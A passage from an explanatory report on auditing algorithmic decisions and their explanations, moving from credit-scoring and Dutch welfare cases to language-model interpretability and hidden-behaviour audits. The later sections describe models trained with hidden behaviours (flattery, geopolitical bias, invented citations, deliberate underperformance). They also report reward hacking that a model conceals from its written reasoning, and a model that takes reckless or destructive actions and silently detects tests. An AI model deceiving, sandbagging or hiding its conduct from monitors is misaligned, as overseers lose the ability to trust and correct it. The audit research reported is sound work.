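This works well for the neural network that refuses everyone from one district. Living there changes the decision for 60% of applicants, so an auditor who tests four pairs has a 97% chance of exposing the rule. As with partial dependence plots, the auditor still has to think of testing the district. If a feature changes only one decision in a thousand, the auditor needs about 3,000 pairs for a 95% chance of finding an example.

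In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) ask how far explanations can reduce the number of queries an audit needs. In their set-up, the auditor knows the type of model the provider uses but can't see the model itself. The provider truthfully answers each query with a decision and an explanation.

Counterfactuals help most. Suppose the auditor knows that the bank's score is a weighted sum, and the bank returns the nearest counterfactual by straight-line distance in thousands of euros. The shortest way to the threshold is in the direction in which the score rises fastest, and the weights determine that direction. The refused applicant needs another 0.3:

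step = 0.3 / (0.02² + 0.05²) × (0.02, −0.05) ≈ (2.07, −5.17)

Adding this step to her income of 30 and debt of 10 gives the counterfactual mentioned earlier, an income of about 32.1 and a debt of about 4.8. The step is parallel to the weights, meaning that the two changes are in the same proportion as the weights.

Suppose the application also includes her age. If age has a weight of zero, changing it would add distance without raising the score, so the nearest counterfactual leaves it unchanged. If age had a weight of just 0.001 and her score were still 0.2, the counterfactual would change her age by about 0.1 years. The auditor can therefore tell from a single query which features the model uses. Without explanations, the auditor would have to learn the weights from approvals and refusals, which would take more queries as the number of features grew.

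This works only under narrow conditions. If the bank used the distance measure based on median absolute deviations, the nearest counterfactual could be an income of 45 with the debt unchanged. That is easier for the applicant to use, but an auditor who applied the same rule would wrongly conclude that debt has no weight. The method also fails for the network with the district rule. A refused applicant from elsewhere would never get a counterfactual that mentions the district, because moving there wouldn't help her.

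Yadav and colleagues also studied anchors and decision paths, which list the questions a decision tree asked on the way to its output:

| Explanation | Type of model | Queries needed in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| None, random pairs | Any | Proportional to 1/ε |
| Nearest counterfactual | Weighted sum | 1 |
| Anchor without exceptions | Weighted sum | About as many as without explanations |
| Decision path | Decision tree | Proportional to the number of nodes in the tree |

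An anchor describes a region where everyone gets the same decision, so the auditor can add cases from that region to the evidence without querying them. How much this helps depends on the region. An auditor who already knew that the score rises with income and falls with debt would learn nothing from "income at most 30 and debt at least 10", because everyone it covers is at least as badly off as the applicant. Typical anchors were more useful in the experiments. On census income data, they more than halved the queries needed to estimate the weights to a given accuracy.

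An auditor who sees decision paths can change one answer on a path to reach a different branch, and repeat this until the feature being checked appears. For a tree with 1,030 nodes that predicted credit card defaults, Yadav and colleagues needed an average of 54 queries to find that the tree used sex, compared with 905 for random testing. Their method counts any appearance of the feature as influence, even if both answers to the question about it lead to the same decision.

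A feature can also be irrelevant in this sense while the group it describes gets much worse outcomes. If a model uses income but not sex, and women have lower incomes, two applicants who differ only in sex get the same decision, but women are approved less often. An auditor concerned about both the effect of sex on individual decisions and the gap in approval rates has to test for each.

### When the provider may be dishonest

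*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) summarises several ways researchers have found to make an unfair model look harmless. Many surrogate models can imitate the same black box about equally well but differ in how fair they appear, so a provider can look for one that has high fidelity and looks fair. LIME and SHAP query the model about invented people, who often look unlike real ones. A model can therefore discriminate against real people but treat the invented ones fairly, so that its LIME and SHAP explanations suggest it doesn't discriminate.

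One defence for auditors is to compare a surrogate's fidelity between groups, as with the 40% for residents of the district. A large difference is suspicious, but it isn't proof by itself because every imperfect surrogate fits some groups better than others. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) reproduced an attack on LIME and SHAP and tested a quality measure called AXE, which always scored the correct explanations above the manipulated ones. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one kind of attack, and a provider who knew the measure might design another to evade it.

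A provider can also choose which true counterfactual to give. In an example from Hinns and colleagues, a lender tells a woman that she would have got a loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. She would also have got it if only her gender had been different. The lender claims to prefer counterfactuals that change the fewest features, so by its own rule it should have given her the one about gender, which changes one feature instead of two.

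Hinns and colleagues simulated a provider of this kind on census data. It claimed to choose the counterfactual with the fewest changes but secretly avoided any that changed sex, relationship or marital status. Its choices for the first 10 people were consistent with the stated rule, but a larger sample of 100 exposed it because eight choices broke the rule. However, the provider could have looked at the results first and then announced a rule that fitted its choices.

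Randomness makes manipulation even harder to detect. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs with different random starting points. In 25 of them, the run that avoided sensitive features produced counterfactuals with fewer changes on average than the unrestricted run. An auditor who saw only the averages could not have told deliberate selection from chance. They therefore recommend that regulators standardise the procedure, require reproducible results, and rely less on catching manipulation afterwards.

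If an auditor can query the model, it is simpler to resubmit the woman's application with only the gender changed. This reveals the omitted reason, whatever rule the lender claims to follow.

Testing a model directly often takes fewer queries than checking its explanations. Estimating an anchor's precision to within 0.05 takes 738 sampled cases, as many as the stability test described earlier. An auditor needs only 59 pairs to have a 95% chance of detecting a feature that changes the decision in 5% of pairs. Yadav and colleagues conclude that testing without anchors is better than verifying them if the provider is likely to lie. One query confirms that a counterfactual leads to the other decision, but confirming that no closer counterfactual exists can be very hard.

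### Catching invented explanations without querying the model

Applicants usually can't submit test cases, but they can pool the letters they receive. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) calculates how many cases such a group would need. It represents a local explanation as a region around a person and a simple rule meant to predict the model's decisions in that region. LIME, gradients and anchors fit this description, but SHAP does not, because its values don't come with a region.

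Suppose the bank sends the applicant the anchor "income at most 30 and debt at least 10". If someone else in the group has an income of 28 and a debt of 12 and got the loan, the anchor has an exception. If enough members meet both conditions, the group can estimate how often the anchor is wrong. If no other member meets them, the group can't tell whether the bank invented the explanation.

The important quantity is locality, written λ, which is the smallest share of the population that any of the explanations' regions covers. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that for any auditing method, there are a model and a set of explanations for which the auditor fails at least a third of the time if the number of cases is at most

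c₀ / (ε × λ^(1 − c₁ε))

where ε is the larger of the auditor's two error tolerances, and c₀ and c₁ are constants. Failure means that the auditor misjudges how many of the explanations are inaccurate. The paper also gives a method whose requirement grows as 1/λ. For small tolerances, the two results nearly match, so halving the size of the regions roughly doubles the number of letters needed.

Regions shrink quickly as models use more features. Suppose a region includes the half of the population closest to the applicant on each feature, and the features are independent:

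| Number of features | Share of people in the region | Others expected in the region among 1,000 letters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 250 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 0.001 |

A provider can't always solve this by choosing larger regions, because a simple rule may become inaccurate. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct data on three concentric spheres, where the model gives one answer on the middle sphere and the opposite on the other two. For a point on the outer sphere, any explanation that uses a straight boundary is either wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of features, which is less than one case in a billion with 20 features.

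One paper concludes that groups of users can never guarantee that explanations are trustworthy, although it accepts that anchors on tables with few features can be checked. *Learning Conditional Averages* (2026) supports the negative result for anchors, because its analysis also requires a large sample when there are many small, separate regions.

The bounds apply to auditors who receive a random sample of cases. An auditor who can submit invented applications doesn't have to wait for a real person to fall within the region. However, the invented applications have to resemble real ones from that region, or the auditor may find errors that would never affect anyone. Passing the check is also only a minimum requirement, because an explanation can match the model throughout its region and still mislead the applicant about what matters.

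### How much access is enough?

More access lets an auditor ask different questions. For the bank's model, the three main kinds would allow the following:

| Access | What the auditor can learn | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Approval rates by group, the effect of changing a feature | Rules that no test application triggers |
| White-box | How the network combines its inputs, exact gradients | Why the bank chose its data and threshold |
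| Outside-the-box | Bias in past loan decisions, results of the bank's own tests | How the finished model treats a given applicant |

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is too limited for a rigorous audit. The results depend on which inputs the auditor thinks to try, and a developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem. Black-box methods also can't separate the parts of a system. If the district rule were a filter in front of the network, an auditor querying the system would see the refusals but not which part caused them. Casper and colleagues add that many counterfactual methods fail to identify which features cause an output, and that white-box access allows more reliable explanations.

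*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* considers black-box access the necessary minimum and gives more weight to the results of queries. Training data and code can't replace these results, because the same data or code can lead to many different models. A black-box test still works after the bank replaces its model. The paper also considers the results more faithful than those of a similar test on human recruiters, who could hide their real preferences during the audit.

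That advantage depends on the bank using the same model for the auditor as for real applicants. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) points out that a platform under outside pressure only has to appear fair. Goyal and colleagues simulated developers who sometimes returned the model's answer for a different person. When the auditing networks received only approvals and refusals, they did no better than guessing, scoring 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Access to the model's numerical output raised that score by an average of 0.08, and access to all its internal layers raised it by about another 0.11. The simulated developers didn't try to fake the internal layers.

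The two positions differ less than they seem to. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* accepts that queries can't reveal a developer's intentions, and Casper and colleagues accept that queries are useful. Black-box access and a large sample are usually enough to detect a gap between groups, if the auditor can trust the answers. One way to check the answers is to resubmit applications that the bank has already decided. If the new answers differ from the original decisions, either the bank has changed its model or it is treating the auditor differently.

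Companies resist deeper access mainly to protect trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run analyses on the company's servers without copying the model, or work on site as nuclear inspectors do. Confidentiality rules like those for financial auditors could provide further protection.

### Proving that an explanation is correct

Cryptography makes it possible to check an explanation without seeing the model. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, do this for LIME with two established tools. A commitment works like a sealed envelope, because it fixes the model's weights without revealing them. A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone performed a calculation on secret data correctly, and reveals nothing else about the data. The procedure is:

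1. The bank commits to its model and fixes LIME's settings before it receives any applications.
2. The applicant sends her data and a random number. A program combines this with a secret random number from the bank to generate the invented applicants, so neither side can choose them.
3. The bank returns the decision, the LIME explanation and a proof.
4. The applicant's computer checks the proof against the commitment.

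The proof shows only that LIME's reported weights are close to the best possible ones, because verifying this is easier and faster than repeating the regression. With 300 invented applicants, a proof for standard LIME took at most about a minute and a half to produce and 0.12 seconds to check. However, the neural networks had only two layers of 16 units, and larger ones would take longer because the proof covers the model's output for every invented applicant.

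The proof prevents the bank from switching models, selecting convenient samples or reporting false weights. It does not show that the explanation is informative or that the model is fair. The bank could have trained the model to discriminate while producing explanations that look innocent, and ruling that out would require a separate proof about the training. The bank could also have committed to a neighbourhood so narrow that LIME finds nothing. The proof also does not show that the applicant's debt was really 10. Other researchers have developed zero-knowledge proofs that a secret model meets a fairness standard, which would address an auditor's question more directly than a proof about LIME.

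### Two Dutch cases

DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, used an algorithm to choose which students to investigate for misuse of the grant for living away from home. PONT Data&Privacy's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (2024) lists the three criteria that raised a student's risk score: vocational education, a short distance from the parents' home and a lower age. These rules are simple enough to understand without an explanation method, but DUO gave some students higher scores without proper justification and never evaluated how the algorithm worked.

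None of the criteria mentions a student's origin, so a test with pairs of students who differed only in origin would have found no effect. But Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reports that the algorithm was twice as likely to label students with a non-European migration background "high risk", because they tend to live closer to their parents after moving out. No explanation of the algorithm could have revealed how staff then chose students for home visits. They chose students with a migration background 6.2 times as often as others, and 1.8 times as often even among students with low scores.

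*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) used a program that searches for groups with unusually many "high risk" labels, without using data on origin. The group it found contained more vocational students and more students living near their parents, which largely repeats the algorithm's own criteria. The researchers needed separate demographic statistics to link this group to migration background. The program looks for differences in outcomes, so it is closer to an outcome test than to LIME or SHAP. Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024) also called the system discriminatory. Cursor's *State Commission* reports that in June 2026 a Dutch commission on discrimination and racism cited DUO when it advised public bodies to stop data-driven profiling.

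Amsterdam chose a readable model for Smart Check, a system that selected welfare applications for further investigation. Lighthouse Reports identifies it as an explainable boosting machine, and it used 15 data points, according to the Dutch government's algorithm register. The city consulted academics and welfare recipients, and corrected the model after early tests showed ethnic bias, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, some biases remained in a pilot with real applications, including against women, and the city scrapped the system.

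Journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw investigated Smart Check as third-party auditors. The Pulitzer Center reports that the city answered their public records request with several versions of the model, along with pilot data on how it had assessed real applicants. They could use the model to examine how Smart Check was meant to work and the pilot data to check how it had treated people.

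## Do explanations of language models help to predict and audit them?

The models in the audits described so far turn a row of data into a score or a label. A language model turns text of any length into more text, so it has no fixed list of features among which SHAP could divide the output. It also gives varied answers to the same prompt, because it chooses each word partly at random. Unlike those models, it can write its own explanation of an answer.

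Suppose the bank gives every applicant's file to a language model and asks for a recommendation. The model recommends refusing one applicant and writes that her debt is too high. An auditor would want to know whether a lower debt would have changed the recommendation, and whether the model has patterns of behavior that nobody has thought to look for. Researchers have tested whether explanations help with both tasks.

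### Five kinds of explanation

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It is the easiest explanation to read, but it may not mention everything that affected the answer.

Other explanations start from activations, the numbers that a network computes internally while it processes a text. For every token (a word or part of a word), each layer of the network produces a list of often thousands of numbers, which mean little to a reader individually. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites such a list as a sum of a few recognisable patterns, called features:

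a ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here a is the activation, b is a constant, each dᵢ is a fixed list of numbers that stands for one feature, and fᵢ is the strength of that feature, which is never negative. There may be tens of thousands of features, but only a few should be active at once. One common way to train the autoencoder is to minimise

‖a − â‖² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

where â is the sum on the right of the first formula, and λ sets the penalty for using features. A language model then labels each feature by reading passages in which it is strong.

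Two newer tools describe activations in sentences. An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. A natural language autoencoder writes a description of an activation without being asked a question, and the description is good if a second component can rebuild the activation from it. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes the core idea as training Claude, the company's language model, to explain its own activations.

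Circuit tracing, which Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic presented in 2025, tracks how features influence each other. It replaces parts of the model with a more readable substitute and draws a graph from the prompt to the output. For a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph might lead from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin". The substitute is a kind of surrogate model, so its fidelity matters too.

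Finally, anyone who can query the model can edit the prompt, collect new answers and see what changes. For the bank's language model, the five kinds of explanation might look like this:

| Explanation | What it might show about the refusal | Scope | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | "Her debt is too high for her income" | Local | Black-box, if the provider reveals the text |
| Sparse autoencoder | Features labelled "debt" and "poor district" are active | Local readings from a global list of features | White-box |
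| Description of activations | "An applicant from a poor district" | Local | White-box |
| Circuit tracing | A path from her address through "poor district" to "refuse" | Local | White-box |
| Prompt edit | With another address, refusals fall from 26 in 30 answers to 3 | Local | Black-box |

### Testing an explanation by what it predicts

Nobody knows the true cause of most of a language model's behaviour, so researchers usually can't check an explanation against it. In 2023, Yanda Chen and colleagues proposed instead testing how much an explanation helps someone predict the model's behaviour on altered inputs, a property called counterfactual simulatability. The experiments on people described earlier used the same idea. For example, if the applicant's debt is the real reason for the refusal, lowering the debt should change the recommendation, but changing the address should not.

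Earlier tests of this kind mostly used planted causes, such as a hint about the answer to an exam question. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, wanted to study behaviour that nobody had planted. Their system, called CHIVE, works in four steps:

1. It runs a language model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collects 30 responses to each.
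2. An AI agent reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time.
3. The agent edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour occurs in 30 new responses to each version.
4. An AI judge scores how well these experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, Google's Gemma 3 model explained a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function picks a random whole number from zero up to one less than its first input, then adds its second input. With inputs of 10 and 2, it therefore returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma treated "max" as the upper limit in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30. Other names had intermediate effects:

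| Names of the inputs | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| max, min | 87% |
| upper, lower | 57% |
| range, offset | 20% |
| a, b | 3% |

The agent also ruled out the surrounding code as the cause, because Gemma was wrong 93% of the time when it was given the function alone. Even a comment explaining what the inputs did only reduced the error rate to 73%. The agent concluded that names suggesting limits misled Gemma. A developer can test this local explanation on other functions.

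Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into claims that an edit would change how often a behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out cases in between. The wide gap makes sense because two rates based on 30 responses each can easily differ by 25 points by chance. A claim counted as true therefore almost certainly reflects a real effect, but for some claims counted as false, the edit may have had a moderate effect.

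### Three tools that did not improve predictions

The researchers then asked whether interpretability tools, which show what is happening inside a model, help to predict the results. An AI predictor read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs, it could also consult one of three tools up to five times. The scores below show how often the predictor gave a true claim a higher probability than a false one, so guessing would score 0.5:

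| Predictor | Conversation only | Activation oracle | Natural language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

Across 1,294 claims about Gemma, no tool improved any predictor's score, and two considerably lowered Gemini's. The tools also didn't help with a second, smaller model, or when the predictor could consult them more often. Several of the researchers had helped to develop the tools, so they had no obvious interest in a negative result.

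The tools' output usually mentioned both the behaviour and what the edit would change, but almost never connected them. The natural language autoencoder's output included a statement that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims. It included weaker hints for 47% of true claims, but also for 30% of false ones, and most of the useful hints repeated information the predictor already had from the conversation.

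In one case, accurate descriptions misled the predictor. A user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt, and stopped using it when the researchers changed that setting. But the autoencoder's descriptions referred to famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that Gemma had chosen the name for its fame.

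Karvonen and colleagues point out several limits to their result. The test is a stand-in for harder questions that no edit can settle, since anyone who can query a model can run the edit instead of predicting its effect. All the behaviours had causes that a clean edit could reveal. The study covered only tools that read activations, so it doesn't show whether circuit tracing would help. The predictor couldn't alter the model's internals, because that would have been close to running the experiment. Some outcomes may be unpredictable for everyone, so nobody knows the highest possible score.

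The researchers still regard the result as a bad sign for the harder questions. That seems right for questions about causes. The result is weaker evidence about whether a model represents a concept at all, such as an applicant coming from a poor district in the bank example, because the tools usually picked up the relevant concepts. But an auditor who wants to know whether the district affects the recommendation would do better to change the address and count how often the recommendation changes.

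### Searching for hidden behaviour

An edit is useful only if the auditor knows what to change. In *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent had to discover a behaviour without knowing what to look for. The benchmark consists of 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it rarely reports when asked. These behaviours include always flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and inventing citations about AI safety.

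The agent could always chat with the model, and in most tests it also had one extra tool. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool, for a total of 896 investigations per tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, which counted as a success if any guess was right. This criterion is generous, because a real auditor would still have to work out which of the ten was correct.

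| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing a raw text, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Continuing from a chosen opening, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Ready-made test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box. They make the model produce text in an unusual way, for example by continuing a document instead of answering a question. A second language model helps by writing many varied prompts at once, and without it the tools were no better than ordinary chat.

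White-box tools gave small and uneven gains. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. They made almost no difference on a comparable group that learned from example conversations, and they lowered the rate by almost four points on the models that resisted questioning most strongly.

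Some effects were much larger than these averages. In one version of a model with a bias against AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 investigations by chatting with the model, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder and in 14 with an activation oracle. The autoencoder had shown features about regulation and criticism of governments, which gave the agent a subject to ask about. Two of the black-box tools did slightly better than the oracle, with 15 successes each.

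Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the agent, which they call the "tool-to-agent gap". They suggest three reasons. First, agents often neglected their tools. In two thirds of the investigations that offered text continuation without a helper, they never used it. Second, misleading output distracted them. Models steered towards honesty often produced confessions to faults they didn't have, and the agents investigated those faults. Third, the agents sometimes failed to work out what the evidence meant. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder showed features about programming competitions, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code.

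For an audit, the practical lesson is to test a tool together with the person or agent who will use it.

AuditBench's main results are also limited to versions of a single model, Llama 3.3 70B, and researchers added the behaviours through narrow extra training. Behaviours added this way may be easier to find than those that arise in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues also think that more work on the tools could improve the results.

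### Why an earlier audit was more encouraging

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues reported a similar test with people, in which three of four teams found a language model's hidden objective. Karvonen and colleagues count this among the audits in which interpretability tools were clearly useful, and explain why their own results were so different.

Narrow extra training tends to leave content in a model's activations that doesn't come from the prompt. If a model has learned to keep a particular word secret, an auditor can look for concepts that are active just before the model answers but appear nowhere in the conversation. Similarly, if someone had secretly trained the bank's model to favour customers of a certain insurer, the insurer might show up in the activations for a file that never mentions it. But if the model had picked up a prejudice against a district on its own, the auditor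 would see nothing unusual in the activations, because the district is in the file anyway.

This doesn't explain why white-box tools also did poorly on AuditBench, where researchers had planted the behaviour. The 2025 teams were human and may have used the tools better than AI agents did. They also investigated only one model, and results on AuditBench varied considerably between models. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an audit by Jordan Taylor and colleagues in which black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests, so the AuditBench ranking of tools may not apply to every kind of hidden behaviour.

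How researchers build a test model can also affect the results. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examines "model organisms", which are models trained to have a known behaviour so that researchers can test tools on them. This training often damages other abilities. In a set of models with a hidden rule for deciding whether to buy a car, the quality of ordinary conversation fell to about 86% of the original model's. In another set, of 19 small models, a white-box tool revealed the trained behaviour more clearly in models that had kept more general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Tests on damaged models may therefore underestimate some tools.

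Wang and colleagues also built 163 models with a bias in answering medical questions, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients. White-box tools helped an AI auditor find this racial bias. Steering the model towards honesty made the audit slightly less successful when the bias was towards aggressive treatment of young patients. Models with better medical knowledge tended to show clearer signs of the racial bias, while models that were better at conversation tended to show fainter signs of a bias about women. These correlations don't show that a model's quality caused the differences, but they do suggest that success rates from a set of test models, including those in AuditBench, can't simply be applied to a model in public use.

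In the same medical models, the auditor without white-box tools did best when the model's written reasoning openly mentioned the bias (correlation 0.79). A model's written reasoning can therefore be among an auditor's most useful evidence, if it mentions what influenced the answer.

### What written reasoning leaves out

Karvonen and colleagues found cases in which a model's stated reasoning didn't reveal what influenced its choice. They asked a small model to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose the cartoon *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses and explained in its reasoning that the show was popular. But the show was first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

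In another case, the reasoning was incomplete rather than wrong. A user asked for an alternative history in which the American president Woodrow Wilson was a fascist dictator. The model described the real, peace-seeking Wilson instead in 29 of 30 responses, and in 27 of them its reasoning didn't discuss how to portray him. When an invented name replaced Wilson's, the peace-seeking description appeared in only 3 of 30 responses.

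Written reasoning may still improve predictions on average. Predictions based on the conversation alone scored 0.87 when the model reasoned in writing and 0.81 in the main experiments, where it didn't. The researchers think the written reasoning is a plausible cause, although the two tests also used different claims.

Asking the model for an explanation afterwards worked less well, because these explanations didn't help other AI systems predict what an edit would do. After training on CHIVE's findings, the models gave more specific explanations, but these were often wrong, so they misled strong predictors even though they helped weak ones. Karvonen and colleagues contrast this with a study by Harry Mayne and colleagues, in which models' explanations did help predict their decisions about tables of data. That task is closer to lending than most chatbot conversations are.

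One study tested whether a model has special knowledge of itself by training two models on the same facts about how one of them behaved. The model learning about itself predicted the effects of edits no better than the other. Earlier studies with planted hints had mixed results, so the question is still open. For now, an auditor has no good reason to give a model's account of itself more weight than another model's account based on the same evidence.

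Training can also make written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which pressure against reward hacking, meaning shortcuts that earn a high score without properly doing the task, affected the model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any model Google released, including Gemini 4 Argon. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with these shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

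Suppose the model had taken 100 shortcuts at the start and that their number also rose by 26%:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

Someone who read only the reasoning would see a modest improvement, but the model was taking more shortcuts and hiding four times as many. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often as before.

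The same problem could affect tools that read activations. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* warns that rewarding models for harmless-looking descriptions of their activations would favor descriptions that satisfy the reader, making them less useful for audits.

### What developers use the tools for

Developers publish a system card with a new model to report how they tested it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes interpretability work. According to the summary *White-Box Interpretability*, the company trained a sparse autoencoder on the model and found features including ones it labelled "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Another summary, *Section 4b*, describes an automated system that regularly sampled conversations from the model's training and used such features to look for reward hacking, deception and distress. This is a reasonable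 use of imperfect tools, because a person can read the flagged conversations and discard the false alarms.

Developers also use the tools to find information that is missing from a model's output. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Interpretability analyses indicate that the model represents these actions internally as transgressive. It also often detects that it is being tested, without always mentioning it in its output. Its written reasoning contains more jargon than that of earlier models and is harder to interpret, which makes other sources of evidence more important.

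Claims about a model's knowledge are much harder to check than claims about its behaviour. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that a natural language autoencoder found signs that Claude recognised a test in 26% of the problems in a programming benchmark. It also cautions that the autoencoder's descriptions can be false and depend on which network layer it reads, so auditors need independent confirmation before they report a finding. Karvonen and colleagues note that developers use these tools in system cards mostly where nobody knows the right answer, and usually present the results with caveats.

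A third use is finding the cause of a fault. Anthropic reports that natural language autoencoders helped its researchers discover why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages. The cause was a problem in the training data. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether the tool was needed for this case and three others published by Anthropic. They gave two older Claude models a description of each fault and asked for possible causes. The right cause was among the first three suggestions at least 60% of the time. The tool may still have helped to pick the right cause from several plausible ones, but it gave no benefit on that task in the CHIVE experiments.

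So far, developers have done much of this work on their own models. That may begin to change, because Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in December in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor". Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work without a common standard to check against.

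Auditors will also need more than an ordinary chat window to use the most successful tools in AuditBench. They must be able to choose how an answer begins or have the model continue a raw text, though they don't need to see the model's internals. An auditor with only the public chatbot would be limited to the method that found 35.5% of the hidden behaviours.

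## What do contesting a decision and assigning responsibility need beyond an explanation?

An auditor can report that a bank's model is biased, and a refused applicant can point out a mistake in her file, but neither can make the bank act. Explanation techniques only provide information, while accountability also needs someone with the right to question the bank and the power to impose consequences.

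### Accountability as a relation

Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, which is whoever the actor has to answer to. A forum can be a court, a parliament, a supervisory agency or a professional body. The relation usually has three stages, shown here for a bank that has to answer to its supervisor:

| Stage | What happens after a refusal | What an explanation of the model adds |
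|---|---|---|
| The actor informs the forum and justifies its conduct | The bank reports how it decided and defends its lending rules | Why the model gave this score |
| The forum asks questions | The supervisor requests records and tests other applications | Ideas about what to ask |
| The forum judges, and the actor may face consequences | The supervisor orders a new decision or fines the bank | Nothing |

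Even in the first stage, the bank must do more than explain its decision, because an explanation doesn't show that the lending rules are acceptable.

Bovens distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information by the possibility of consequences. These can be informal, such as bad publicity, and can come from someone other than the forum. Ombudsmen and audit offices usually can't enforce their findings, but they report to parliaments that can put pressure on ministers. An auditor that can't fine a bank can therefore still contribute to accountability if a regulator acts on the audit. A bank that publishes its formula on a website is transparent, but it isn't accountable unless a particular forum examines what it published.

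An explanation may achieve little alone, as a school exam scandal in England shows. In Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI*, Jessica Newman describes how students learned that a simple algorithm had set their grades partly from their schools' past results, a method that favoured rich schools. They understood this well enough to protest in cities around the country. Newman argues that users shouldn't have to judge whether a system is good enough or force changes when it isn't, and that explanations also need independent audits and liability rules.

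### Justification, recourse and contestation

People who ask a bank for reasons may want to do quite different things with them. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, separate three purposes:

| Purpose | Question | Who has to produce the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Should the bank use this model at all? | The bank and its experts |
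| Recourse | What can I change to get a loan next time? | The bank |
| Contestation | Was this refusal wrong, and should the bank revoke it? | Mostly the applicant |

"An income of 45 would have been enough" is useful for recourse, but it gives the applicant no reason to think the refusal was a mistake. To contest the refusal, she might want to know whether the bank would have approved a man with the same income and debt. She can't act on that information, so it doesn't help with recourse. Huang and Grote conclude that people can't expect one counterfactual explanation to serve both purposes.

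How much evidence she needs depends on whether she wants the decision reviewed or reversed. Evidence meets a triggering standard if it shows a serious enough possibility of error to start a review, and an overturn standard if it is enough to reverse the decision. Huang and Grote use the triggering standard in their definition of contestability. Explanations look more useful by that standard than by the overturn standard, which other researchers use.

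### What makes a decision wrong

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, take the stricter approach. They judge a decision by the principles that the decision-maker itself accepts. Suppose a bank wants to lend to people who will repay, and is willing to approve anyone whose chance of repaying is above 90%. There are then three decisions to compare:

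- The normatively correct decision is to approve the applicant if she would in fact repay.
- The epistemically correct decision is to approve her if p(x) > τ. Here x stands for her true features, p(x) is the real probability that someone with those features repays, and τ is the bank's threshold of 0.9.
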